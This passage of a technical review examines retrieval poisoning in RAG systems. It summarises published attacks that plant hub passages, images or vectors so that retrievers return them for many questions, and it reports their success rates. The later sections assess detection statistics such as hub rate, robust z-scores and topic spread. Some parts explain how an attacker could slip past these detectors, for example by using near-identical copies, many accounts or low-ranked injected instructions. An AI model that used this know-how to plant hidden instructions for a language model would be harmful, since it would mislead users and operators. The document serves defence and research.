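The same test shows that an attacker may not need any questions. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas aimed passages at the centre of the documents' embeddings instead of the questions' embeddings. On both versions of Contriever, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus affected more than 80% of questions in two smaller collections. One of these had 8,674 documents, so 0.01% is about one passage. The method had very little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

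These passages were strings of unconnected words. When Zhong and colleagues required each one to begin with a readable false claim about the government, a single passage affected 11.7% of questions on Contriever, down from 84.2%. Ten passages affected 59.6%, down from 98.1%. A document that has to carry a message usually can't match as many questions, because the message takes up space and pulls the embedding towards its own subject.

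### Writing the vector instead of the text

An attacker who can write to the vector database, which stores the embeddings, doesn't need to find words that produce a suitable embedding. In the Black-Hole Attack, Li and colleagues inserted embeddings exactly where they wanted them and attached text afterwards. The text could be fluent and look harmless because it didn't affect the ranking.

The researchers added planted vectors equal to 1% of the corpus, which is about 52,000 vectors for HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages. When they put all the vectors near the overall centre, these took up about 30% of the top-ten results. When they used the centres of more than 3,000 clusters instead, the share on HotpotQA rose to between 68% and 77%, depending on the embedding model. The paper gives roughly 80% as the general result for this method, but its detailed figures for MS MARCO, a collection of web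 passages, are only 30–55%. These results are good evidence for the geometry, but because the tests used so many planted vectors, they are poor evidence for what one document could do.

On several datasets, the centres of question clusters were better targets than the centres of document clusters. Questions are usually short and similar in form, and their embeddings tend to lie apart from those of the passages that answer them. Li and colleagues embedded questions from public datasets with the target's model, clustered them and used the cluster centres as targets. On HotpotQA, the planted vectors then took up 93% of the top-ten results, compared with 77% when the centres came from the corpus itself. On MS MARCO, the question centres did worse, with 39% compared with 55%. The method took more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 datasets. It failed on the other four, where questions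 and documents had very similar embeddings, which left no separate region to occupy. An attacker who roughly knows how people phrase questions may therefore do well without knowing what this company's staff will ask.

Most people who can add a document cannot set its embedding directly, because the system calculates it from the text. An attacker can do so if an organisation imports a dataset with ready-made embeddings, unless the organisation recalculates them from the text.

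### Covering many subjects with a set of texts

In the main test of *UniC-RAG*, the attacker had 500 questions on varied subjects and planted 100 texts, one for each group of about five similar questions. On average, at least one planted text was among the results for 93.2% of the questions. With the corpus of 47.8 million Wikipedia chunks, at least one was in the top five results for 87.6% of the questions.

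The paper also compared ways of grouping the questions, which shows how much harder it is to match unrelated subjects. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked in the top five for 72.2% of questions when each text had to match five questions picked at random, and for 94.2% when the five questions were similar. On MS MARCO, the figures were 61.2% and 84.4%. On HotpotQA, the grouping made almost no difference because planted texts nearly always ranked in the top five. Large groups were difficult to match even when the questions were similar. Two texts that had to match 54 questions between them succeeded for only 53.7%.

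These tests used Contriever with the dot product, the combination that Zhong and colleagues attacked most successfully, so other systems may well be harder to attack. If the texts are separate documents, each appears for only a handful of questions, and a count of the subjects of those questions will be low.

### What an outsider can do without the model

The experiments assume very different kinds of access, and the most impressive numbers come from attackers who had the most of it.

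| Work | Knowledge of the embedding model | What the attacker adds | Knowledge of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Full | Text | A training set of similar questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full in the main tests | An image | 100 captions |
| *UniC-RAG* | Full | Text | All target questions in the main test |
| Li and colleagues | Use of the same model, or a copy of stored embeddings | Vectors | None |
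| Tamber and Lin | None | Text | The question or its main words |

An attacker could plausibly have full knowledge of the retriever, because many systems use models that anyone can download. But passages made for one retriever rarely work on another. When Zhong and colleagues tested this, the passages affected fewer than 0.5% of questions even between the two versions of Contriever, and none between different families of retriever. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas also got 0% in most cases. Passages made for Contriever had no effect on BM25 either.

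Planted images transferred better, but only between similar models. Zhang and colleagues made the images with three models and tested them on a fourth. An image ranked first for about 76% of captions if one of the three models closely resembled the fourth, and for 0.1–0.2% otherwise. They also attacked a demonstration image search by the database company Pinecone without knowing exactly which model it used. The planted image ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%, again in a collection of 200.

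Someone who knows nothing about the model can still use the very old method of putting a question's words into the text. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this on five embedding models. They inserted a known question at the start of a random passage and ranked the result against all of MS MARCO. With one insertion, the passage ranked first in 0–6.8% of cases, depending on the model. With three, it ranked first in 12–20% of cases and in the top five in 34–47%. The larger of two models from the same family was not consistently more resistant.

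Dense search is therefore still vulnerable to a form of keyword stuffing, although the attacker had to know the question. Inserting only the question's main words worked less well, and 5–9% of passages ranked first after three repetitions. Tamber and Lin also tried the reverse, adding an unrelated sentence to a passage that answered the question. Passages of about 100 words written by a language model ranked first 15–39% of the time with the sentence added. Such a passage reads normally apart from that sentence, and the attacker doesn't need to find a good passage in the corpus.

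Tamber and Lin aimed each passage at one question and did not test whether it would also rank for others. An outsider who wants one document to rank for many questions could put many such passages into a long file, like Aim Labs' email. At best, each passage would succeed about as often as the rates above, because the outsider would have to guess the questions.

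## Which statistics show that a document is retrieved too often and too widely?

A defender can run a large set of test questions against the index and record which documents the retriever returns for each one. The number of questions that retrieve a document shows whether it is retrieved too often, and the range of their subjects shows whether it is retrieved too widely. The defender can measure both however the attacker made the document match many questions, because the retriever still has to return it for those questions.

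### Counting hits

The defender runs M test questions and records the top-k for each. A document gets a hit every time it appears in one of these lists, and its hub rate is its number of hits divided by M:

hub rate = hits / M

If the system re-ranks its results, the defender should count hits after re-ranking, because those are the documents the model reads. The Cisco detector built by Habler and colleagues can do this.

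The average hub rate is k/N, where N is the number of documents in the index. Each question produces k hits, so M questions produce M × k hits, or M × k / N per document, and dividing by M gives k/N. A planted document can't change this average, because every hit it gains is one that another document loses. The average is slightly lower if a minimum score sometimes makes the system return fewer than k documents.

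For example, in an index of 50,000 documents, each stored as one item, a scan with 10,000 test questions and a k of 10 produces 100,000 hits. The average document therefore has 2 hits and a hub rate of 0.02%. Two of the documents, A and B, have 90 hits each, so their hub rate is 0.9%, 45 times the average. The scan needs thousands of questions to find such documents reliably. With only 100 questions, each of the two would have about a 40% chance of getting no hits.

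A defender can also calculate the hub rate of a document that isn't in the index yet. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, store the similarity between each test question and its k-th ranked document. A new document would get a hit for every question where its similarity is higher than the stored value.

Counts like these predate RAG. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. They found that these counts become very uneven as the number of dimensions grows, with a few points, called hubs, appearing very often. Hubs therefore occur naturally, and a count 45 times the average doesn't prove that anyone planted document A or B.

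The software library scikit-hubness defines a hub as a point whose count exceeds a chosen multiple of k. When every point serves as a query once, the average count is k, so the threshold is a multiple of the average. This rule is easy to explain, but the right multiple depends on how uneven the counts normally are in the index.

### From a count to a robust z-score

The usual way to account for this unevenness is the ordinary z-score, which subtracts the mean from a count and divides by the standard deviation. It works badly when the index contains hubs, because the standard deviation is calculated from squared distances from the mean, so one extreme count can inflate it. If the standard deviation in the example is 3, a document with 90 hits has a z-score of (90 − 2) / 3, or about 29. Suppose an attacker then adds one document that the retriever returns for half of the test questions. Its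 5,000 hits raise the standard deviation to about 22.6, and the score of the document with 90 hits falls to 3.9. An alarm threshold of 5 would then miss that document.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco give this distortion as their reason for using the median instead. The robust z-score of a document with x hits is:

robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is the middle count when the documents are sorted by hits. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the middle value of the documents' distances from that median. If the median and the MAD are both 1 in the example, documents A and B each score (90 − 1) / 1.4826, or about 60. The median is below the mean of 2 because a few documents get many hits. The attacker's document with 5,000 hits is only one high value among some 50,000 counts, so the median and the MAD would probably both stay at 1, and A and B would keep their scores.

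The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. Hit counts don't follow one, so turning the score into a probability is misleading. Habler and colleagues point out that a z-score of 6 has a probability of about 1 in 500 million under a bell curve. Pathak and Sharma scored the 1,000 most retrieved documents in an unpoisoned corpus of 100,000, and half of them scored 6 or more, which is at least one in 200 of all documents in the corpus.

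The robust z-score also ranks documents in the same order as their hit counts. If reviewers always inspect the 100 documents with the most hits, the score doesn't change which documents they inspect. It is useful when the defender wants to set a fixed alarm threshold or combine frequency with other signals. Habler and colleagues consider documents with a score above 5 potential threats, but by default their detector labels the top 1% of documents high risk and the next 1% medium risk, whatever their scores. In the example, it would label 500 documents high risk even if the corpus were clean.

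### When most documents have no hits

The example has twice as many hits as documents. In an index of a million documents, the same 10,000 questions would produce only 100,000 hits, so at least 900,000 documents would have none. The median and the MAD would both be 0, and the formula would divide by zero. This always happens when M × k is less than half of N, and it can happen when M × k is well above that, because so many of the hits go to hubs.

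Habler and colleagues ran their detector on a million passages from MS MARCO, using 10,000 test questions and a k of 20, so at least 80% of the passages had no hits. Their paper mentions "numerical stability guarantees" for the robust z-score, but it doesn't give the formula or explain what the software does when the MAD is zero.

Pathak and Sharma avoid dividing by zero in a version of the score that they calculate separately for each topic. They use hub rates and keep the denominator at or above 1/n, where n is the number of test questions. A rate of 1/n is one hit, so when the median and the MAD are both zero, the score equals the number of hits. Their results for the whole corpus are consistent with this. The typical natural hub had a hub rate of 0.0011, or about 6 hits from 5,571 test questions, and a robust z-score of 6.0.

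With this solution, a document with 90 hits scores 90. If the defender doubled the number of test questions, the document would score about 180, although its hub rate would barely change. A threshold chosen for one scan is therefore wrong for a scan with a different number of questions.

Li and colleagues ignore every item without hits, take the median hit count of the rest, and remove any item with more than twice that median, which avoids the division. The rule is simple but very strict. In the index of 50,000 documents, the median among documents with hits might be 2, and the rule would then remove every document with five or more hits. That could easily be thousands of documents, most of them honest.

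Asking more questions also helps, but a large index requires many of them. With a million documents and a k of 10, the defender would need at least 50,000 questions for half the documents to get even one hit, and in practice far more. For most large indexes, it is probably simpler to rank documents by hub rate and inspect as many as the reviewers have time for.

### Measuring spread over topics

Documents A and B have the same hub rate and the same robust z-score, so frequency can't tell them apart. To see whether their hits come from related questions, the defender sorts the test questions into topics. Habler and colleagues do this with k-means, a standard method that groups embeddings lying close together. The defender then counts each document's hits in every topic and divides by the document's total to get the shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Topic spread is the normalised entropy of these shares:

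topic spread = −Σ pₜ × ln(pₜ) / ln(T)

T is the number of topics, and a topic without hits adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if all the hits come from one topic and 1 if every topic has the same number of hits.

In the example, the 10,000 questions form 20 topics of 500 questions each. Document A has 81 hits in one topic and 9 in another, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The sum of −p ln p over these shares is 0.325, and dividing it by ln(20), about 3.00, gives a spread of 0.11. Document B has 5 hits in each of 18 topics, so its sum is ln(18), about 2.89, and its spread is 0.96.

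| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 90 |
| Hub rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Robust z-score | 60 | 60 |
| Topics with hits | 2 | 18 |
| Hits in the largest topic | 81 | 5 |
| Topic spread | 0.11 | 0.96 |

Document A resembles the expenses policy in the small log at the beginning. The questions that retrieve document B are much harder to explain by a single subject, so a reviewer should open it first. Document A's low spread doesn't prove that it isn't poisoned, because a document planted to attract questions about expenses would have the same retrieval record. The defender has to compare such a document with others on the same topic to find it.

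The result depends heavily on how the defender divides the questions into topics. Suppose k-means splits A's main topic into four, for taxis, hotels, meals and mileage, and the 81 hits divide evenly among them. There are now 23 topics, and A's spread rises from 0.11 to 0.50 even though its hits haven't changed. The formula ignores how closely topics are related, so it treats taxis and hotels as no more alike than taxis and printers.

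Unequal topic sizes also distort the spread. If one topic contained 5,250 of the 10,000 questions and the other 19 had 250 each, a document retrieved for 1% of the questions in every topic would have a spread of only 0.70. Habler and colleagues calculate spread from raw hit counts, which has this problem. A defender can correct it by dividing the hits in each topic by the number of questions in that topic before calculating the spread.

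### Spread from only a few hits

Spread is unreliable for documents with few hits, and nearly all documents in most indexes have few. One hit always gives a spread of 0. Three hits from three unrelated topics, like those of the office notes in the small log, give ln(3) / ln(20), or 0.37, the highest possible value for three hits. Even a document that the retriever is equally likely to return for each of the 20 topics would average only about 0.67 with 10 hits, because by chance some topics supply two hits and others none. With 90 hits, the average would be about 0.96, the same as B's spread.

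Reviewers can learn almost nothing from a low spread based on three hits. Habler and colleagues' published procedure calculates spread for every document, with no minimum number of hits. It would be safer to calculate it only for documents with perhaps 30 or more hits, and to show reviewers the number of hits next to the spread. The minimum is a matter of judgement, and a higher one leaves more documents without a spread score.

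A system that searches only by matching words has no question embeddings to group. In that case, Cisco's detector switches off both spread and its stability test. However, the defender can still calculate spread, because the formula needs only a topic for each question and a list of hits. The topics can come from another source. For example, a help desk may already sort its questions by department. The defender could also run an embedding model on the questions just to group them, without changing the search.

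### Weighting hits by rank and distance

A document that ranks first for 90 questions probably has more influence on the answers than one that ranks tenth for 90 questions. Habler and colleagues therefore multiply each hit by a weight for its rank and another for its distance from the question. A simple rank weight is 1/r, where r is the rank. With this weight, the first document's 90 hits count as 90 and the second document's count as 9.

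The weighting also reduces the score of documents that reach the top-k only because the corpus has nothing better. But the language model usually reads all the retrieved texts, so an instruction hidden in the tenth-ranked document may still work. An attacker whose documents rank low would therefore benefit from the weighting.

Weighting also changes the expected average. With weights of 1/r and k = 10, each question adds a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, to the documents' counts instead of 10, so the average in the example falls from 2 to about 0.59. The defender has to recalculate the median and the MAD from the weighted counts.

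### What happens when the questions change slightly

Habler and colleagues also test whether a document keeps its hits when they alter the questions. They add random noise to every number in a question's embedding, scale the embedding back to length 1, and run the search again. Stability is the average number of hits after several such changes divided by the original number, so a document that keeps all its hits scores 1. By default, the detector runs this test on only the 200 documents with the highest hub scores.

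If document embeddings have length 1, noise of size σ changes each document's similarity to the question by a random amount, typically about σ. Scaling the question back afterwards doesn't affect the ranking. A document therefore stays in the top-k if its lead over the documents just outside it is large compared with σ.

The default σ of 0.01 is only large enough to remove documents that barely made the list. In a separate experiment, Habler and colleagues used 0.15. This is a drastic change, because it is about half the average cosine of 0.311 that Zhang and colleagues measured between an image and its own caption.

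The detector treats high stability as suspicious because, according to Chang and colleagues, normal documents enter and leave the results as questions shift, while planted hubs stay. This is plausible for a hub that an attacker has optimised to outscore other documents on many questions. But an expenses policy that answers questions about taxis much better than any other document would also outscore the rest by a large margin, so it would be stable too. High stability alone is probably weak evidence of poisoning.

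In the experiment with a σ of 0.15, Habler and colleagues instead treated low stability as the suspicious sign. They compared optimised hubs with hubs made by averaging the embeddings of varied documents. Hit counts changed by less than 4% for the optimised hubs and by up to 68% for the averaged ones. They conclude that the stability test can catch averaged hubs because these hubs are fragile. However, the detector's combined score gives stability a positive weight, so a fragile hub scores lower than a stable one with the same number of hits. To catch both kinds, the defender would need an extra rule, such as an alarm for frequently retrieved documents that lose most of their hits when the questions change.

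### Combining the signals

Cisco's detector multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. These are the default weights:

| Signal | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust z-score | 1.0 | Many hits overall |
| Topic-specific hub score | 0.5 | Many hits within one subject |
| Cross-modal penalty | 0.5 | Hits from another medium, such as an image returned for text questions |
| Topic spread | 0.3 | Hits from many subjects |
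| Stability | 0.2 | Hits that survive noise |

The detector can first convert every signal to a scale from 0 to 1, which greatly changes how documents A and B compare. If it uses only frequency and spread and leaves both z-scores at 60, A scores 60 + 0.3 × 0.11, or 60.03, and B scores 60.29. Spread then hardly matters, and a document on one subject would rank above both if it had one more hit than B. If the conversion turns both z-scores into 1, A scores 1.03 and B scores 1.29, so B's wider spread gives it a clearly higher score.

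The paper doesn't make clear which version produced its results. The weights add up to 2.5, so no document could score above 2.5 if every signal ran from 0 to 1, yet the paper reports combined scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs. Those scores don't fit unconverted z-scores either, because the paper reports z-scores above 20 for planted hubs on its two image collections. A defender should check the scale of each signal before choosing a threshold.

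Instead of adding frequency and spread together, the defender can first select documents with an unusually high hub rate and then sort those by spread. This ranks B above A without any need to choose weights, and reviewers can see which of the two measurements caused the alarm.

### Adding up chunks, copies and senders

In the example so far, each document was a single item in the index, but in most systems each hit is for a chunk of a document. Suppose B is a file of 18 chunks, each on a different subject and with 5 hits from one topic. Every chunk has a robust z-score of 2.7 and a spread of 0, so none would trigger an alarm. The defender has to combine the hits of all 18 chunks to recover B's 90 hits and spread of 0.96.

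The index therefore has to store each chunk's source file. When calculating a file's hub rate, the defender should count each question once, even if several of the file's chunks are in the top-k for that question. Otherwise, a file that fills all ten places for one question would get ten hits from it.

Longer files collect more hits. At 2 hits per chunk, a file of 18 chunks would have 36 on average, so B's 90 hits are 2.5 times the expected number, which is much less striking than 45 times. A staff handbook of 200 chunks would have about 400 hits from many topics and might come first in the list every time. It makes more sense to compare each file with others of similar length and purpose.

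If the attacker splits the material among files, the defender has to add up hits by sender or uploader and by source, such as a website or an imported dataset.

Totals by source would make it much easier to detect the Black-Hole Attack, in which the roughly 52,000 vectors that Li and colleagues planted in HotpotQA took up to 77% of the top-ten places. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 questions would retrieve the planted vectors 77,000 times, but each one only about 1.5 times on average, so a list of the most retrieved items might not include any of them. If they all came from one imported dataset, a total by source would show that 1% of the corpus received 77% of the hits.

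Near-identical copies can hide a hub as well. If an attacker plants 30 copies of a document and they share 90 hits, each copy has 3 hits and a robust z-score of only 1.3. Cisco's detector groups items whose embeddings are very close together and, if the index stores a fingerprint of the text, items with exactly the same text. It also reduces the weight of large groups, because these are often harmless templates such as standard email footers. That could help an attacker who plants many copies, so it would be safer to check who added a group before reducing its weight.

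Totals by uploader fail if the attacker uses many accounts and varies the text. Pathak and Sharma propose also monitoring for many new documents that are each below the alarm threshold but cluster in the same region of the embedding space. They didn't test attacks with several coordinated documents, so how well this would work is still unknown.

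## How well do these statistics separate planted documents from honest ones?

Two research groups have planted hubs in document collections and checked whether retrieval counts reveal them. Habler and colleagues tested Cisco's detector on collections of about 5,000 items, and Pathak and Sharma tested a simpler count on 100,000 documents. Both groups detected nearly all the hubs that many questions retrieved. But some honest documents also have high counts, and reviewers may spend most of their time checking those.

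### Cisco's detector on three small collections

Habler and colleagues tested two image collections, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes), and one text collection, FiQA (financial texts). They added 10 planted hubs to each image collection and 5 to FiQA. They made a hub by adjusting a vector in 1,000 steps to be as similar as possible to 200 questions, so that it would attract all kinds of questions. The hubs had no real picture or text behind them, so they were probably stronger than any hub an attacker could create by uploading a file.

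The detector ran 10,000 test questions with a k of 20 and ranked all items by their combined score. Habler and colleagues then counted the planted hubs among the top-ranked items, up to a fixed alert budget (the number of documents reviewers agree to inspect).

| Collection | Planted hubs | Documents inspected | Hubs found | Planted share of inspected documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
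| Food-101 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| FiQA | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

When reviewers inspect 20 documents and only 10 are planted, the best possible planted share is 50%. In both image collections, the lowest-ranked hub placed between 11th and 20th, so at least one honest picture scored higher.

These results are good, but they come from only 25 hubs, all made with the same method. Even if each hub counts as an independent trial, finding 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 56% to almost 100%. The software that made the hubs also wasn't designed to evade the detector, so the test doesn't show how well detection works when an attacker tries to avoid it.

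### What topic spread added

Habler and colleagues also ran the detector on Food-101 with only some of its signals, to see what each one contributes. With frequency alone, it found 4 of the 10 hubs at a budget of 0.1% (about five documents) and 8 at 0.2% (ten documents). With topic spread added, it found 5 at the smaller budget and all 10 at the larger one.

The paper describes this as a gain of 10–20 percentage points, which here means one or two hubs. Spread plausibly helps, because these hubs attracted questions from many subjects, but a difference of two hubs in one collection is weak evidence of how much it helps.

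The paper's results are also inconsistent. At the 0.2% budget, the detector found all ten Food-101 hubs using frequency and spread, but only nine in the main test, which used every signal. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One of the other signals may have moved a hub down the list, or the numbers may come from different runs. Elsewhere the paper claims the detector found all the planted hubs in the image collections at a budget of 0.1%, which is impossible because that budget covers only five or six places in the list and there are ten hubs.

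There is also little evidence that spread distinguishes planted hubs from honest documents with high counts. The reported averages for spread compare only hubs planted for all questions with hubs planted for one subject. Habler and colleagues say that normal items have a lower spread than hubs planted for all questions, but give no figure for natural hubs, the honest documents a reviewer is most likely to mistake for planted ones.

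### A million passages with nothing planted

Habler and colleagues ran the detector on a million MS MARCO passages from real Bing search results to see how it behaves on a large collection without an attacker. Of these passages, 99% scored below 2.3 and 99.9% below 5.0. The top 2,000 all scored below 10, whereas the planted hubs in the small collections scored 13 to 17. The paper therefore recommends investigating any document that scores above 10.

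If that threshold worked, it would produce no false alarms in a million passages. But Habler and colleagues didn't plant any hubs in MS MARCO. Their comparison is valid only if a planted hub would score about the same in a collection 200 times as large, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

Both scans produced 200,000 hits, which is about 40 per item in the small collections but 0.2 per passage in MS MARCO. The robust z-score depends on the typical count, so a combined score of 13 may mean something different in the two settings. A planted hub with the same number of hits might score far above 17 in MS MARCO, depending on how the software handles a typical count of zero.

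However, a planted hub would probably get fewer hits in MS MARCO, because it would have to outrank many more good matches. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested texts planted for one set of questions against new questions on the same topic. The share of new questions that retrieved at least one planted text fell from 90.8% among 10,000 documents to 9.6% among 100,000. A vector optimised to attract all questions might lose fewer hits, but the scores from 5,000 items aren't enough to estimate how many.

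The audit also treats every passage as honest. The passages come from the web, so some of the high scorers could be search spam that the detector was right to flag. The audit is useful evidence that ordinary web text rarely gets extreme scores from this detector. Testing whether planted hubs do would require planting them in the same million passages and rerunning the scan.

### Planted hubs among 100,000 documents

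Pathak and Sharma planted the hubs in the same corpus they used to measure false alarms. It had 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine, and was larger than Cisco's small collections. They calculated the hub rate each document would have if added to the index, using 5,571 test questions that the attacker had not used to make the hubs. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of 5,000 randomly chosen honest documents would exceed it, and kept it fixed.

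The check caught all 24 hubs planted to attract questions on any subject. Pathak and Sharma also planted topic-specific hubs, which the software could push away from questions on other topics. At the main setting, which they had chosen in advance, these hubs appeared for an average of 59% of questions on their topic, and the check caught all of them. With a stronger push, the hubs appeared for only 25% of questions on their topic, and the check caught 92.5% of them. These hubs were still effective by Pathak and Sharma's standard, which requires a hub to appear for at least 20% of questions on its topic.

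These hubs were also vectors without text. To test a more realistic attack, Pathak and Sharma used software to find strings of 32 tokens whose embeddings came close to the intended vectors. In five runs, the check caught 100%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 79% of these text hubs, an average of 91%.

The strings weren't fluent language, so a reviewer who opened one would probably notice a problem immediately. A text that also has to read normally and carry a message would be harder to make into a hub, as Zhong and colleagues found when they required a readable false claim. It would probably get fewer hits, making it less harmful but also harder to detect. The 91% is therefore a better guide than the results for vectors, but it may still be too optimistic for a document an attacker would upload.

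The detection rate also depends on the embedding model. At the main setting, the check caught every topic-specific hub on four of the five models tested, but only 58% on the fifth, e5-large-v2. A defender who switches embedding models should therefore repeat the test, not just recalculate the threshold.

Pathak and Sharma also ran Cisco's detector on their corpus, which is about 20 times as large as the ones in the original tests. The detector caught all the vector hubs, which independently supports Cisco's results.

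### False alarms on honest documents

Pathak and Sharma measured false alarms separately for several kinds of honest documents. They then repeated the whole test on another corpus of 100,000 documents from encyclopedias and general web sources.

| Honest documents | Flagged in the first corpus | Flagged in the second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% | 0.9% |
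| Natural hubs | 86.2% | 93.6% |

The check flagged definitions and overviews no more often than it flagged random documents, which is reassuring because one might expect a glossary or an introduction to match questions on many subjects. It also flagged none of the 1,500 Simple English Wikipedia passages that Pathak and Sharma tested against the first corpus.

However, they excluded natural hubs when they chose the definitions and overviews, so an overview that attracted an unusual number of questions may have been missing from this group. The test shows that most general documents aren't hubs, but it gives little evidence about how many natural hubs are general documents.

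### What makes an honest document a hub

Every large collection has natural hubs, and they have several causes. One is the geometry of embeddings, which favours documents near the centre. Such a document doesn't have to cover many subjects, and may just be short, vague or badly scanned.

The encoder can make the problem much worse. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 MS MARCO passages and 6,980 questions, with ten results per question. With the worst version of its encoder, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any result. The remaining 2,550 passages, none of them planted, shared 69,800 hits, or about 27 each, which is 39 times the average of 0.7 for the whole collection.

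Most encoders are much better than that, but natural hubs still occur. In a clean collection of 3,248 images, *MINER* (2026) counted how many of 8,231 queries had each image in their top ten. The most retrieved image appeared for 212 queries, a hub rate of 2.6%, which is about eight times the average of 25 queries per image.

Other natural hubs have high counts because they are useful. *NeighborRetr* (2025) points out that standard image search tests label only one item as correct for each query, although others may be relevant too. It separates good hubs, which are relevant to the queries that retrieve them, from bad ones, and tries to reduce only the bad ones. The expenses policy in the small log at the beginning would be a good hub. A defender who removed every document with a high count would remove some of the company's most useful pages.

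The same natural hub can also be a good result for some questions and a bad one for others. Zhang and colleagues searched a collection of 200 bird photographs, one for each species, using 5,724 other photographs as queries. Each photograph in the collection was therefore the right answer for about 28 queries, but some ranked first for as many as 100, so up to 72 of those results were wrong.

### An alarm at four questions

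The 86% figure suggests that the check hardly separates natural hubs from planted ones. Pathak and Sharma reach the same conclusion and say reviewers need to look at where such documents came from. But the figure depends heavily on the threshold they chose.

The threshold was a hub rate of 0.0007, so a document triggered the alarm if it was retrieved for about four of the 5,571 test questions. With ten results per question and 100,000 documents, the average document was retrieved about 0.6 times. Four retrievals is roughly seven times the average, but still few enough that an honest document on a popular subject could easily reach it.

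Pathak and Sharma defined natural hubs as the 1% of documents retrieved most often. They set the check's threshold to flag the top 1% of a random sample by almost the same measure, so it was bound to flag most natural hubs. It didn't flag all of them, partly because they had selected the hubs with a larger set of questions than the check used.

The false-alarm rates of 1% and 86% come largely from the same documents. If natural hubs make up 1% of the corpus and the check flags 86% of them, they account for alarms on 0.86% of all documents, about three quarters of the 1.2% that the check flagged in the random sample. The defender therefore doesn't have to inspect a large extra group of natural hubs.

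The table converts the hub rates from the first corpus into numbers of test questions. The last three rows are averages for topic-specific hubs planted as vectors.

| Document | Hub rate | Test questions that retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Average document | 0.01% | 0.6 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.07% | 4 |
| Median natural hub | 0.11% | 6 |
| Natural hub at the 99th percentile | 0.29% | 16 |
| Planted hub that appears for 25% of its topic | 1.1% | 61 |
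| Planted hub that appears for 59% of its topic | 6.6% | 368 |
| Planted hub that appears for 93% of its topic | 21.1% | 1,175 |

Natural and planted hubs look much easier to separate here than the 86% suggests. A threshold of 16 questions would still be far below the average for planted hubs at the main setting. It would flag only about 1% of the natural hubs, or around 10 documents in the corpus of 100,000, compared with roughly 1,000 at the original threshold.

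A higher threshold would probably miss more planted hubs, though. The check missed 7.5% of the planted hubs that appeared for a quarter of their topic, even though these hubs averaged 61 hits. Some must therefore have had no more than about four hits, and others may have had between four and 16. The paper doesn't give hub rates for the text hubs, so it isn't clear how many of them a threshold of 16 would catch, but it would probably be fewer than 91%.

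### How large the gap can be

The largest published gap between natural and planted hubs comes from image search. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, the average image ranked first for five of the 25,000 captions and the strongest natural hub for 102. The planted image ranked first for 21,136 captions, 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

The ratio would be smaller if it were based on places in the top ten, because no item can appear for more than 100% of questions. If the strongest natural hub appears for 2.6% of questions, as in *MINER*'s collection, even a planted hub that appears for every question has only about 39 times as many hits, though a defender could still hardly miss that gap.

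The gap nearly disappeared in the hardest test, which used the 200 bird photographs. With one embedding model, the planted picture ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Choosing a threshold between the two in advance would be very hard, because a slightly different collection could easily have a natural hub twice as strong. The planted picture rarely ranked first in this test but was usually in the top ten, so counting top-ten places might have shown a clearer difference.

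Both tests used images, so they are only a rough guide to text search. Pathak and Sharma's results are more relevant there and lie between these extremes. At their main setting, the planted hubs averaged 23 times as many hits as a natural hub at the 99th percentile, and those that appeared for a quarter of their topic had about 4 times as many.

### Ten planted documents in a million

When poisoned documents are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains ten planted hubs, and a check catches all ten but also flags 1% of the honest documents. The check produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 is for a planted document. At five minutes per document, reviewing all the alerts would take one person more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

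The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, still assuming that the check catches all ten.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Planted documents among the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Cisco's tests planted ten hubs among 5,000 items, which is 200 times the proportion in this example. That helps explain how 90% of the inspected pictures could be planted. Finding all ten hubs in an image collection also meant flagging 1 to 10 honest pictures, or 0.02–0.2% of the collection. At the same rates, a search for ten planted hubs among a million documents would produce 200 to 2,000 false alarms.

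Reviewers can read the alerts in order of score, starting with the highest. If the planted hubs have the highest scores in the corpus, reviewers will find them within the first few documents, even if the threshold has produced 10,000 alerts. The ranking therefore matters more than the threshold when a defender scans an existing corpus. But the defender still needs a threshold to admit or reject documents automatically, or to trigger an alarm.

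A good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested DRS, a poisoning detector that analyses embeddings instead of counting retrievals. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, DRS flagged 3.5% of honest documents in a medical test and 10.3% across four other tests. In the corpus of a million documents, a 10.3% rate would mean about 103,000 false alarms.

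The threshold is especially unreliable if the defender sets it with few documents. As *Ranking Is Not Deciding* notes, with 200 honest documents, the 99th percentile is the second-highest score, so one unusual document can change it a lot. Pathak and Sharma used 5,000, which leaves 50 documents above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on other random documents from the same corpus was close to the target. A threshold for a 0.01% false-alarm rate would need far more documents, because on average only half a document in 5,000 would score above it.

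### What a high score says about a document

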